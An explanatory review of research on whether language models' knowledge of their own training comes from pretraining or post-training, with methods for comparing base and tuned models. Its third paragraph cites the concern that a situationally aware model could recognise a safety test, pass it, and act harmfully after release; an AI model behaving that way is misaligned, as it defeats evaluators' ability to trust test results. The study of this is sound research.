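# Comparing base and post-trained language models to find where knowledge of their own training comes from

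## Base models, post-trained models and three explanations of self-knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When asked, most chatbots built on these models will say that they are AI systems. Many can also name the company that made them and outline how it trained them. Training self-knowledge is true information about a model's own training that the model can state or act on.

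Developers make a chatbot in two phases, so it is not obvious where its knowledge of its own training comes from. Pretraining teaches the network to continue text from an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to answer as an assistant, which produces a post-trained model, also called a chat-tuned or instruct model. The knowledge may have entered in pretraining, entered in post-training, or entered in pretraining and become visible only in post-training. Some researchers combine these three explanations. To decide between them, researchers put the same questions to a base model and to chat-tuned versions of it.

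The origin of a model's self-knowledge matters for safety testing. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) warned in *Taken out of context* that a model with enough knowledge of this kind could recognise a safety test, pass it, and take harmful actions after release. They also thought this knowledge might be easier for people to control if it came from tuning than if it emerged in pretraining. Its origin also affects how to interpret what models say about themselves. Šekrst (2026) notes in *Who Put the I in AI?* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to interviewing each model it retires about its development and deployment. If developers wrote the answers into the training data, the interviews are evidence of what that data contained.

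### What each training stage rewards

In pretraining, the network receives the start of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights (its internal numerical settings) to make the token that actually followed more probable. This rewards the model for predicting documents well, most of them written by people. It gives no extra reward for true statements the model makes about itself. The documents still contain a lot of information about AI. Berglund and colleagues point out that The Pile, a corpus assembled before chatbot transcripts became common, contains papers, web pages and code that describe AI development in precise detail.

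Mid-training keeps the same objective, but late in the process developers train the model on a selected set of documents. They can make as much of this set about AI as they like. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used a phase of this kind to train on stories and descriptions of AI systems that behave admirably.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage of post-training. The model still predicts the next token, but now in example dialogues in which an assistant answers a user well, so it learns to imitate the assistant. Most of the text about AI in these dialogues is an AI talking about itself.

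Developers next train the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose the better of two candidate answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Some laboratories generate the comparisons from a written set of principles. A last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and the model has little occasion to talk about itself.

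Šekrst measured how unevenly self-description is distributed across these stages. OLMo 2 is an open model whose developers published the training data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from each stage. Šekrst searched its SFT and preference data and two pretraining corpora, the Pile and the newer Dolma, which is used as a proxy for OLMo 2's exact pretraining mixture. The figures are occurrences per billion tokens.

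| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | SFT data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I am a language model" | 0.00 | 0.03 | 41 | 146 |

Phrases in which a narrator reports a machine's speech, such as "the chatbot said", occur 1,415 times in Dolma and 138 times in the Pile. Pretraining text therefore includes speech by machines, but mostly as reported by a narrator. The SFT data amount to 0.65 billion tokens against 4 trillion in pretraining, roughly one part in six thousand, yet they had a far larger effect on how often the model referred to itself as an AI. Such first-person references appeared in 1.8% of the base model's continuations, 31.1% after SFT, 33.5% after DPO and 33.8% in the finished model. All of these results concern set phrases,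 which carry no information about a model's training beyond the fact that the speaker is an AI.

Researchers disagree about whether post-training rewards models for accurate statements about themselves. Berglund and colleagues write that RLHF does. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which deals with how models describe their own behaviour, holds that nothing in training selects for accurate self-models. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different facts. An annotator knows that the speaker is an AI, probably knows which company makes it, and can mark down an answer in which it claims to have had a childhood. But the annotator has no access to the model's internal states, as Šekrst stresses, and so cannot reward a true report of them over a false one. Many details of training fall in between. The developer has records of the corpus size and the order of the stages,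 but the annotator has seldom seen them.

### Facts, self-location and introspection

A model can have the same general knowledge of language model training as a human engineer, for instance that developers start with web text and later use human ratings. It has self-locating knowledge when it knows that a fact about some model is a fact about itself. It introspects when it gets information about itself from its own internal states, rather than from text it has read or behaviour it has observed. Whether a model can tell how sure it is of an answer is a question about introspection. A common test for introspection is whether the model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can with the same outside evidence.

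Berglund and colleagues used general and self-locating knowledge to define situational awareness. On their definition a model M is situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

- (i) M knows, in technical detail, the full development process of models like M, including training, testing, evaluation and deployment.
- (ii) M can recognise which stage of that process it is currently in.
- (iii) M's knowledge in (i) and (ii) is self-locating.

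They explain the last clause with an example from analytic philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia so severe that he does not know who he is. He reads in a newspaper that an actor called Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be this man. A language model could likewise know how developers test models of its type, and what answers would score well, but not use this in a test because nothing connects the knowledge to its own output.

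An appendix turns the definition into something testable. M knows a proposition φ if it outputs "Yes" to every wording of the question "Is φ true?". Condition (iii) then becomes a conditional about rewards. Write R(y | x) for the reward that M receives for output y on input x. If M knows that ŷ is the output with the highest reward, then M outputs ŷ:

knows_M( argmax_y R(y | x) = ŷ ) ⇒ M(x) = ŷ

Berglund and colleagues do not claim that this is a particularly good formalization, and it has two drawbacks for comparing base and post-trained models. It conflates knowledge with motivation, since a model that knew which output would score best but had no tendency to seek the score would fail. The yes-or-no test for knowledge also favours post-trained models, because a base model may well continue one question with another, as text on the web often does. The formula is still useful because it tests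 self-location through a model's behaviour. Reciting "I am a language model" is not enough to pass, and a model could pass without using the word "I".

Most of a model's knowledge about its own training requires general facts plus self-location, which means recognizing which model it is. Introspection can hardly supply this knowledge, because a model could not discover a company's name or the date its corpus closed by looking inward unless some training text had already put them there. Introspection could matter for knowledge of what training did to the model, such as the habits it acquired or how reliable its answers became.

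### Prediction alone

One explanation is that self-knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, because a network that learns to predict text well enough will also learn how developers make language models and come to apply this knowledge to itself. Berglund and colleagues set out the case for this idea, without endorsing it, in an appendix that they call speculative.

Their first argument is that self-location could improve a model's predictions. Suppose a model trains on a dataset called "The Pile v5.1", which includes a paper about the almost identical v5.0 and the code that built v5.1. The paper and code contain the names of people who asked for their documents to be removed, the dates between which the builders collected each source, and the rule for deleting duplicates. If the builders dropped any document that shares 2,000 tokens with another, then a document that has matched an earlier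 one for 1,999 tokens must differ at the next. A model that used this information would predict a few tokens slightly better, and training would tend to preserve whatever made that possible. To use it, the model has to treat the text it is predicting as a sample from the dataset in the paper, which is self-location in the sense of the formula above, even though it doesn't involve an "I".

The other argument is based on simplicity. As models improve, they build more detailed internal representations of the world, including earlier language models, the companies behind them and the hardware they run on. At some point it may be simpler for these representations to include the fact that the model is itself a language model than to leave it out. That fact would explain several oddities of the model's position. Its training documents come mostly from online sources based in the United States in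 the 2020s, a tiny and skewed share of everything people have written. Text by similar language models is unusually easy for it to predict, because it can draw on its own processing. Its training data may also contain transcripts in which people test what similar models understand about themselves.

It is unclear how much any of this helps. Berglund and colleagues concede that a model might learn the same regularities from examples before the paper about the dataset could add anything. They do describe a case where only the document helps, a corpus that contains many texts followed by their own hash (a scrambled code that a program computes from a text) and also contains the program. Real corpora offer few such cases. In 2023 they judged that base models at the level of GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best and failed conditions (ii) and (iii). GPT-3 dates from 2020, so that judgement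 is weak evidence about newer base models, which have been trained on years of writing about chatbots.

### A persona that post-training writes

The opposite explanation is that a model's knowledge of its own training comes from post-training. A base model continues a prompt in whatever voice the text implies, such as a novelist's or a forum user's, and none of these voices is its own. So before post-training, there is no "I" for the facts to be about. Post-training creates the assistant persona, the character that a post-trained model speaks as, and supplies the facts about that character, including who made it and how. A contributor to the discussion of *the void*, an essay about the assistant character, made the same distinction by calling the language model a simulator and the character it produces a simulacrum.

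This argument is fairly strong for a model's name and maker. Developers normally close the pretraining corpus before they release the model, so the corpus cannot contain reports about the finished product. If the model can still give its own name, the developer most likely added that information later.

Šekrst comes closest to this view, concluding that supervised fine-tuning is what makes models speak as an AI in the first person. Šekrst gave models the same forty test items at many points in their training. Of 42,500 continuations from Pythia-410M, a small open model trained on the Pile, 62 appeared to contain a first-person claim to be an AI, but on inspection all 62 were accidents of wording. The OLMo 2 base model made 765 such claims, but 74% of them came when the prompt asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. When the prompt simply asked the question, the rate of such claims was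 0.8%. The ratio of continuations with a first-person AI to those that mentioned an AI in the third person rose from 0.058 at the end of pretraining to 1.95 in the finished model.

These results fit the explanation, but they do not test whether it accounts for models' knowledge of their own training. The questions were about consciousness and inner life, and the models, at 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, were too small to show what a large base model can do. There is also some evidence against the pure version of the view. The OLMo 2 base model could already write a chatbot that denies having feelings when a story called for one, so the character did not have to come from post-training.

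Post-training also did not give the character a consistent biography. When Šekrst asked the post-trained OLMo 2 for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. When asked "Are you conscious?", the same model said no in 23 of 25 attempts, typically beginning with "As an AI language model". Tuning seems to have installed a set of answers to familiar questions. If facts about training enter in the same way, a model might name its maker correctly when asked but not use that fact anywhere else.

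### An ability that tuning brings out

A third explanation is that the base model already has the ability and post-training only makes it show. Marks and colleagues say the general idea is common among AI developers, and illustrate it with programming. A base model has seen both good and bad code. It can write good code but often does not, because good code is not always the most likely continuation. Post-training draws out the existing skill. The same reasoning could apply to self-knowledge. A truthful answer from a language model is rarely the most likely text to follow a question on a web page, so a base model's ordinary output would understate what it can do. Getting a model to show such an ability, by prompting or light training, is called elicitation.

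They describe how far elicitation accounts for post-training in general as "very poorly understood" and cite results on both sides. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small pretrained models appeared to learn from scratch, during fine-tuning, how to solve difficult chess puzzles.

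A result by Lu and colleagues (2025), also covered in the survey by Marks and colleagues, bears more directly on self-knowledge. Lu's group found a direction in models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a text, that appears to encode a post-trained model's identity as an AI assistant. Pushing the activations the opposite way seemed to make models lose this identity. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, which favours elicitation, but there it appears to represent helpful, assistant-like human characters. This suggests that the assistant's manner predates post-training, while the knowledge that the assistant is a machine may arise only during post-training.

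*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight base models of 1 to 9 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The post-trained models answered both with and without the chat template, which consists of the special tokens and role labels that mark who is speaking. An AI judge scored each answer to a prompt about the model itself from 0 to 2 for how strongly the model referred to itself. Base models averaged 0.72, post-trained models without the template 1.27, and post-trained models with it 1.90. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 12%, 36% and 53% of answers, respectively. Changing the weights added 24 percentage points, and adding the template added another 17.

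So base models do refer to themselves, and tuning increases this, which fits the elicitation view. But one of the prompts asked the model to describe what was happening "computationally" as it generated its response, which strongly suggests that the speaker is a computer. All eight base models also date from after the release of ChatGPT, so their training data probably included chatbot transcripts that they could imitate. And the judge scored self-reference without checking whether the model's statements about itself were true.

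### Facts from pretraining, the "I" from tuning

Some researchers combine the three explanations, suggesting that pretraining supplies the facts and tuning supplies the first-person identity they describe. Berglund and colleagues propose that papers, textbooks and code in the pretraining data teach a model how developers build language models, which satisfies condition (i), and that fine-tuning then rewards the model for accurate statements about itself. They doubt that fine-tuning teaches many new concepts, because it is a very small share of training and often includes a penalty for drifting far from the earlier model. They leave open which stage will matter more in future models.

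Marks and colleagues reach a similar position by way of characters. In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a network a distribution over personas drawn from real people, fictional characters and AI systems, both real and fictional. Each training example in post-training then acts as evidence about which persona the assistant is. If h is a hypothesis about the assistant, and a training example pairs input x with output y, the weight of h changes roughly as Bayes' rule would have it:

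P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h)

An AI character is much more likely than a human one to say "I am an AI", so training on such replies makes the model more likely to portray an AI character. Marks and colleagues say that one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the assistant is an AI. The model can then apply what it learned about AI systems in pretraining to the assistant, which would explain how a small amount of tuning can produce wide-ranging self-knowledge. The account also allows for new learning. No character in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so post-training has to teach it, and the model learns it as something that the assistant knows.

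The same mechanism should produce mistakes, because the speaker can take on facts that are true of someone else. Marks and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing "our ancestors" and "our biology" when explaining why humans crave sugar. In another example, a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Both are failures of self-location in models that had been through full post-training. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they consider its strictest version, in which fine-tuning only reweights existing hypotheses, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

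### What the three explanations and the mixed view predict

Three comparisons would help to distinguish the three explanations and the mixed view. The most direct comparison questions a base model with a prompt that encourages truthful answers without supplying them. Correct answers would be evidence against the view that post-training supplies the persona and its facts. They would not be enough to decide between the remaining views, which also depends largely on whether the base model still applies the facts to itself when the prompt never says that the speaker is a language model.

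Another comparison uses a base model whose corpus lacks text about AI. The Pile only partly meets this condition. It has almost no text in which assistants speak in the first person, but it includes technical papers on language models, so a model trained on it could learn how developers make language models without any examples of one introducing itself. The last comparison keeps the base model fixed and changes the tuning data, for example by training the assistant to name the wrong developer.

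| View | Well-prompted base model | Base model whose corpus lacks text about AI | Change in the tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | States facts about its training and applies them to itself, even when the prompt does not present the speaker as an AI | Has neither the facts nor the self-location | Alters style; the underlying knowledge stays |
| Post-training writes the persona | Fails, or repeats what the prompt supplies | Gains the same self-knowledge from tuning as any other model | Alters the stated facts directly, true or false |
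| Tuning brings out an existing ability | Succeeds once the prompt does the work of tuning | Has no facts for tuning to bring out; abilities that do not rest on such text may remain | Alters how often the knowledge shows; the best achievable accuracy stays |
| Mixed view: facts from pretraining, "I" from tuning | Describes language models correctly in the third person; applies this to itself only if the prompt says that it is one | After tuning, calls itself an AI but knows little beyond what the tuning data contain | Alters which model the speaker takes itself to be; facts about that model follow from pretraining |

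## How to question a base model without supplying the answer

A post-trained model normally treats "Who trained you?" as a question addressed to it. A base model treats it as the opening of a document, which on the web might be an interview with a boxer, a quiz or a science fiction story, and the model may continue any of these. If it names a boxing coach, a grader will mark the answer wrong, even though the model may have learned a good deal about how developers train language models. A post-trained model's higher score on such questions therefore reflects its tendency to answer them as well as its knowledge.

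Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that the same problem affects any test of a base model's reasoning. Good textbooks print wrong answers to explain them, so a base model given "Question: … Answer:" may write a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. They found passages like this in an open pretraining corpus, including one about a common mistake in applying supply and demand. In tuning data, by contrast, the text after the assistant's marker is always meant to be a good answer. They conclude that scores from base and post-trained models differ in kind, and that findings about one do not carry over to the other.

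That conclusion is probably too strong for factual questions. Chan and colleagues show that a base model can reach a valid conclusion by following a word pattern in the premises. But it is very unlikely to give its own corpus size or cutoff date correctly across many wordings of the question unless the information was in its training data or in the prompt. Once researchers have ruled out the prompt and lucky guesses, such as naming the most famous developer, correct answers are evidence that the information was in the training data, but wrong answers remain ambiguous.

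Prompts can also give away the answer. Ending the text with "Assistant:" indicates that the next speaker is probably a chatbot, since the label usually means that in recent web text. "You are an AI" gives away even more. Šekrst measured how much wording matters by presenting ten statements, such as "I have feelings" and "I am made of parameters", in five kinds of prompt. The table shows how often the OLMo 2 base model and the final post-trained model gave a denial.

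| Prompt | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question and answer | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Story in which someone asks a chatbot | 53.6% | 35.6% |
| "You are a system with no inner life whatsoever", then the question | 53.6% | 92.0% |
| Report of how "the model" responded when asked | 31.2% | 30.4% |
| Quoted statement, with its source to be filled in | 10.4% | 2.4% |

Depending on the prompt, tuning appears to raise the rate of denial by 38 percentage points, leave it almost unchanged, or lower it by 18. If a researcher used only one of these prompts, the choice of prompt would determine which result they reported. The base model's percentages are also rough, because the scoring program counted ordinary uses of words like "no" as denials.

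### Plain dialogue and unrelated examples

The simplest remedy is to write a plain-text dialogue in which a true answer is the natural next line, but it is hard to choose a label for the speaker who answers. Most speakers who answer questions in pretraining text are human, so a neutral label such as "A:" tends to produce a human speaker. When Šekrst asked Pythia-410M whether it was conscious, the continuations included someone discussing meditation and an interviewee answering a reporter. A label that rules out human speakers, such as "Chatbot:", supplies part of the answer. A heading stating that every reply is accurate encourages truthfulness without identifying the speaker, but it leaves unclear whom "you" refers to.

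This means plain dialogue tests self-location as much as factual knowledge. Researchers can separate the two by also asking the question in the third person ("How do developers train large language models?") and comparing the scores.

Few-shot prompting puts several solved examples before the real question to show the model what format to use and that the answers should be correct. The examples should not reveal the knowledge or skill being tested. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) used this method to test whether base models understand text that looks garbled to people. The eight examples were in ordinary language, so the models could learn the answer format from them but not how to read the garbled text. Accuracy on the garbled text averaged 38% and 42% in the two sets of results, roughly half of what the models scored on ordinary text. This showed that some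 of the ability existed before tuning.

A self-knowledge test could use example questions about rivers and chemistry to avoid mentioning computers, but these look like a school quiz, where "Who trained you?" is out of place. Personal examples ("Where did you grow up?" "In Leeds.") would make the question fit but imply that the speaker is human. Because every set of examples influences the model's answers, researchers should give several sets to both models and report how much the scores vary across sets.

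Scoring free text is another source of error. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 model where a quoted sentence came from, the scoring program counted 72 of the 250 continuations as claims to have an inner life, but all 72 only repeated the quotation. For the base model, classifying whole continuations instead of first sentences changed about a fifth of the labels.

### Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers

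Researchers can avoid free text by giving the model a prompt x and a list of possible answers, then calculating how probable the model finds each one. For an answer a made up of n tokens, a common score is the average log probability per token:

score(a | x) = (1/n) · Σₜ log P(aₜ | x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

This works the same way for base and post-trained models, because neither has to generate an answer. The main weakness is that common phrases score well whether or not they are true. Šekrst gave OLMo 2 the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared six possible next words. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, "access" had 96% of the six words' combined probability, and "feelings" had 0.13%. This is more likely to be because "I don't have access" is a very common phrase than because it accurately describes the model's limits. The phrase occurs about 34 times as often as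 "I don't have feelings" in Dolma.

One correction is to subtract the score that the same answer gets after an uninformative prompt x₀:

adjusted score(a) = score(a | x) − score(a | x₀)

A positive result means that the question made the answer more likely. The result depends on the choice of x₀ and on which answers the researcher listed. The best of six listed answers may still be one the model would almost never write on its own. So fixed answers can help detect knowledge that a model doesn't express, but they don't show what it would tell a user.

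### The same prompt for both models

Most comparisons give the base model plain text and the post-trained model its chat template, so they change the weights and the format together. Šekrst separated the two by running the post-trained OLMo 2 models again on plain text. Without the template, the finished model referred to itself as an AI in 5.2% of continuations, down from 33.8% with it. The base model did so in 1.8%. In continuations of the sentence about having no inner life, removing the template lowered the finished model's denial rate from 92.0% to 48.8%, slightly below the base model's 53.6%.

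On these measures, most of the apparent effect of tuning depended on the template, but the changed weights also had an effect. When Šekrst used the same plain text at each stage, the probability share of "feelings" rose from 0.13% in the base model to 24.6% after supervised fine-tuning. In Maczan's comparison of larger models, however, the weights mattered somewhat more than the template.

Both formats affect a post-trained model's answers. Plain text is unfamiliar after chat tuning and may hide knowledge the model has, while the template brings out the assistant persona and its rehearsed answers. Giving the template to the base model doesn't solve this, because the template's special tokens normally never appear in pretraining and so mean little to that model. A fair report would give scores for the base model on plain text, the post-trained model on the same plain text, and the post-trained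 model with its template. If a model can state facts about its training only with the template, those facts are probably tied to the persona, whereas knowledge that appears in both formats depends less on how the conversation is set up.

### Subtracting the general gain

Tuning makes models better at answering questions of every kind, even when the prompts are identical. To find out whether it improved self-knowledge in particular, researchers need a matched set of questions for comparison. For example, they could ask the base and tuned models about their own training, then ask both equally difficult questions about the training of other models.

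| Invented scores | Base model | Post-trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Other models' training | 55% | 75% | 20 points |

Tuning raised the score on other models by 20 points, so the same amount of the gain on the model's own training is probably general improvement. That leaves

(70 − 40) − (75 − 55) = 10 points

that are specific to questions about itself. The raw gap of 30 points was three times as large. Experiments that plant a concept in a model's activations need a similar baseline, namely how often the model reports one when nobody has planted anything.

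The calculation assumes that a gain of one point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. This is doubtful, since moving from 75% to 95% removes four fifths of the errors, while moving from 40% to 60% removes only a third. A useful check is to repeat the subtraction in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The gain is then 1.25 on the model's own training and 0.90 on other models, a difference of about +0.35. This is still positive, so the conclusion holds. If the questions about other models had been easier and the scores had gone from 75% to 95%, the difference would still have been 10 percentage points, but it would have been −0.59 in log-odds and the conclusion would not have held.

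A 10-point difference may also be noise. With 200 questions of each kind, and treating the four scores as independent, its standard error is about 6.7 points. Distinguishing it from zero at the usual 95% level would take roughly 340 questions of each kind.

"Did people rate your answers during training?" has a different correct answer for the base model and the post-trained one, so it can't be scored the same way for both. Many other questions have the same answer for every language model. A model that says it learned from web text, for example, may only be describing language models in general. The most useful questions therefore have answers that differ from one model to another.

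Adding "You are a language model" to the prompt would help to explain the remaining 10 points. Suppose this raises the base model's score on its own training from 40% to 50%, and the other three scores stay the same. The gain on its own training is then 20 points, the same as the gain on other models, so there is no extra gain specific to the self. This would suggest that the base model already had the relevant facts but did not apply them to itself until it was told what it was. If its score stays at 40%, telling it that it is a language model is not enough. It may lack the facts, or it may need to know which language model it is, which researchers could test by adding its name to the prompt.

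If the prompt includes a sentence telling the model what it is, the test must exclude any question that the sentence answers directly. A false sentence, such as "You are a chess program", is also worth trying. If the model then describes a chess program's training, it is following the prompt, and the improvement in its answers after the true sentence is weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

### Why "base model" is not a clean category

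These methods assume that a base model has not already learned to behave like an assistant. That assumption is less safe than it was in 2020, because the web now contains many chatbot transcripts and some developers train their base models on instruction data (requests paired with good responses) before releasing them.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on the effect of adding instruction data to pretraining. Two versions of a model with 1.9 billion parameters were trained further from the same checkpoint. One received natural text, including a larger share of books, papers and encyclopedias. The other received the same mixture plus 7% instruction data. The instruction data raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, from 43.75 to 51.21, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 12.81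 to 28.89. The score on one test of everyday common sense fell from 63.21 to 57.80. Neither version had been through chat tuning, so both would count as base models. A researcher who used the version with instruction data as the base model in a comparison would credit pretraining with skills that usually come from tuning.

Instruction data can also appear throughout pretraining. *FineInstructions* (2026) turned ordinary documents into instructions and answers, then pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on converted datasets of about 23 billion and 300 billion tokens. A model made this way has had no separate tuning stage, but it has been trained to answer questions from the start.

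Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of base model they have. Li and colleagues note that developers rarely say whether they included instruction data in pretraining. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclosed about 41 models from 17 families, points out that access to a model's weights does not guarantee access to its training data. One simple check is to give the model an empty prompt and see what it writes. Question-and-answer pairs suggest instruction data, but ordinary prose does not rule it out.

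Models with open data allow a better check. OLMo 2 did not pick up the standard disclaimer about feelings during pretraining, although Šekrst had predicted that it gradually would because Dolma includes some chatbot transcripts. In the fixed-answer test, "feelings" never had more than about 2% of the probability from the first billion tokens to the end of the first pretraining stage at four trillion. It stayed as low during a second stage of up to 47 billion tokens.

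The transcripts may have had a different effect, since a small amount of chatbot text may be enough to teach a base model to play a chatbot without making it write as one by default. OLMo 2 made no first-person claims to be an AI after one billion tokens of training. It was making them by 147 billion, and they became no more common after that. Most of them came in stories about a chatbot, and Pythia-410M made no genuine ones. The two models also differ in size and in the amount of text they trained on, so the corpus may not be the only reason for the difference.

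### Crossing the corpus with the tuning

A stronger experiment would vary the pretraining corpus and the tuning separately. Researchers would pretrain models of the same size on text from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then give each the same modern tuning. They would test every model before and after tuning, using the same prompts and the subtraction described above. The tuning data should say that the assistant is a language model but leave out most facts about its training, so that correct answers about the omitted facts must come from somewhere else.

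A pre-ChatGPT corpus from 2020, such as the Pile, still contains papers on language models, while one from 1930 does not. Including both in the comparison would separate the effect of having facts about language models from the effect of having first-person examples.

| Pretraining text | Describes how developers make language models | Contains chatbots speaking as themselves | What the tuned model's score would show |
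|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1930 | No, apart from leaks | No | How much self-knowledge tuning can supply alone |
| Up to 2020 | Yes, for models of that time | Hardly any | Whether facts from pretraining are enough once tuning supplies the "I" |
| Up to 2025 | Yes | Yes | What chatbot transcripts add, compared with the 2020 model |

Similar scores for the three tuned models would support the view that post-training creates the persona. If tuning raised the scores of the 2020 and 2025 models much more than the score of the 1930 model, that would support the mixed view. A high score for the 2025 model before tuning would support the view that prediction alone is enough. The 2020 and 2025 corpora also differ in their coverage of newer training methods, so the questions would have to be about methods that appear in both.

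Researchers would have to do the tuning themselves, because models already tuned by developers differ in ways that are hard to reconstruct. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) tuned public base models on 37 known tasks to compare instruction tuning with few-shot prompting.

Nobody appears to have published the full experiment with questions about self-knowledge. Šekrst comes close, testing base models from both periods, but includes post-trained versions only of OLMo 2. The full experiment would also need a version of Pythia with the same tuning.

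Two experiments on values have used much of the design. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) took four models whose pretraining data contained different text about AI and gave them the same fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference training, on 270,000 pairs. Models pretrained with more positive text about AI remained better aligned (closer to their developers' intentions) afterwards. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared a model whose pretraining was meant to instil a persona's values with an ordinary one. Before tuning, the persona model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and the ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). After the same fine-tuning, they scored 66.7% and 55.2%.

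These results are about behavior, and knowledge of training may work differently. But they show that pretraining can have an effect that is almost invisible until after tuning, so a base model that fails a self-knowledge test could still have learned something in pretraining that matters later.

Models trained only on historical text could fill the 1930 row. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It also describes a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation but trained on web text. The project's download page, *talkie 13b* (talkie-lm), offers the twin as a base model for controlled comparisons. The historical model does worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap on tests of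 knowledge, so a comparison of self-knowledge would again need matched questions on other subjects.

Levine and colleagues also released a tuned version, but it's a poor fit for this experiment because they tried to keep modern ideas out. Ready-made chat data would have taught the model modern knowledge and expectations about assistants, so they built the first tuning examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Some modern influence still got in. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the model's answers during preference training, and an earlier version of the model wrote in listicles after reinforcement learning. Later information also got into the pretraining text, since the model has knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

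In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went further to prevent leaks from tuning. They trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. In the main tuning data, every answer could use only words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any answer that broke the rule. Claude Opus, a modern model, still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and human reviewers then checked them.

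The crossed experiment would instead deliberately tune a historical base model and its modern twin on modern assistant data. The historical model would probably learn to say "I am an AI language model", since the tuning data would contain the phrase many times. But the model would have read almost nothing about computers, so it is much less clear what it could correctly infer from the phrase. Neither Levine's group nor Luo's reports such a test, although both have released the base models it would require.

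## Names, makers and the claim to be a language model

"I am a language model" is true of every language model. Far fewer models share a name or a maker, and very few share a training cutoff date, so correct answers about these are better evidence of self-knowledge. Base models can already say they are language models, and they also give names and makers. But the main published comparison of the names given by base and post-trained models counts only wrong names, and there has been little research on what models say about their cutoff dates and training methods.

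### Calling itself a language model

Maczan compared 6,400 answers from eight pairs of base and post-trained models in the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. Tuning made self-reference 2.4 times as strong, but the base models still referred to themselves at over 90 times the level of the control baseline. Maczan concludes that self-reference emerges during pretraining and that tuning amplifies and reshapes it.

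The figure of 90 is less impressive than it looks because the control level was so low. The base models' average score was only 0.72 out of 2. If the ratio uses that scale, the control answers averaged less than 0.01, and even a low score would be a large multiple of that. The ratio does show that base models bring themselves up when the prompt is about the speaker, rather than at random.

Maczan also gives the effect of tuning as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

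d = (mean after tuning − mean before tuning) / standard deviation

Post-trained answers scored higher than base answers on self-reference (Cohen's d = 0.80). If the scores followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true of a short scale, a random post-trained answer would score higher than a random base answer about 71% of the time, so the two groups overlap a good deal.

The effect on the first token of the answer was much larger. Maczan measured the token's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. Tuning lowered this entropy by d = 3.38, which leaves almost no overlap between values before and after tuning. But assistants open most answers in a few standard ways, whatever the subject, so the drop probably comes from learning the format.

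Maczan's last measurement used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a list of activations h from inside the network and computes

w · h + b

The probe classifies the activations as post-trained if the result is above zero and as base otherwise. The researcher fits w and b to labelled examples. Maczan's probes were right 89% to 99% of the time on activations from the middle layers, which Maczan takes as evidence that the differences between the models are substantial.

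That result does not mean that either model knows which one it is. Tuning changes the weights, which changes the activations on almost any text, so a probe could probably distinguish a base model from a copy tuned only to write recipes. The probe also learns from labelled activations of both models, whereas each model computes only its own. The probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the difference the probe found. To test that, researchers could push the activations along w and see whether the model's answer to "Has anyone tuned you to follow instructions?" changes. They could also check whether the probe is more accurate on prompts about the model than on prompts about cooking.

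Other measurements of the same kind gave mixed results. *LLM self reference language in multilingual vs English*, an exploratory comparison, measured how narrowly models focus their attention (the weights they give to earlier tokens) when processing prompts about themselves. Tuning brought this narrowness closer to its level on neutral prompts in Llama and Mistral models, but not in Qwen.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared the words a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, used to answer introspective questions. The table shows how often each word appeared. Rates below about 9% were too low to distinguish from noise.

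| Word | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| experience | 15% | 35% |
| understanding | 16% | 34% |
| philosophy | under 9% | 34% |
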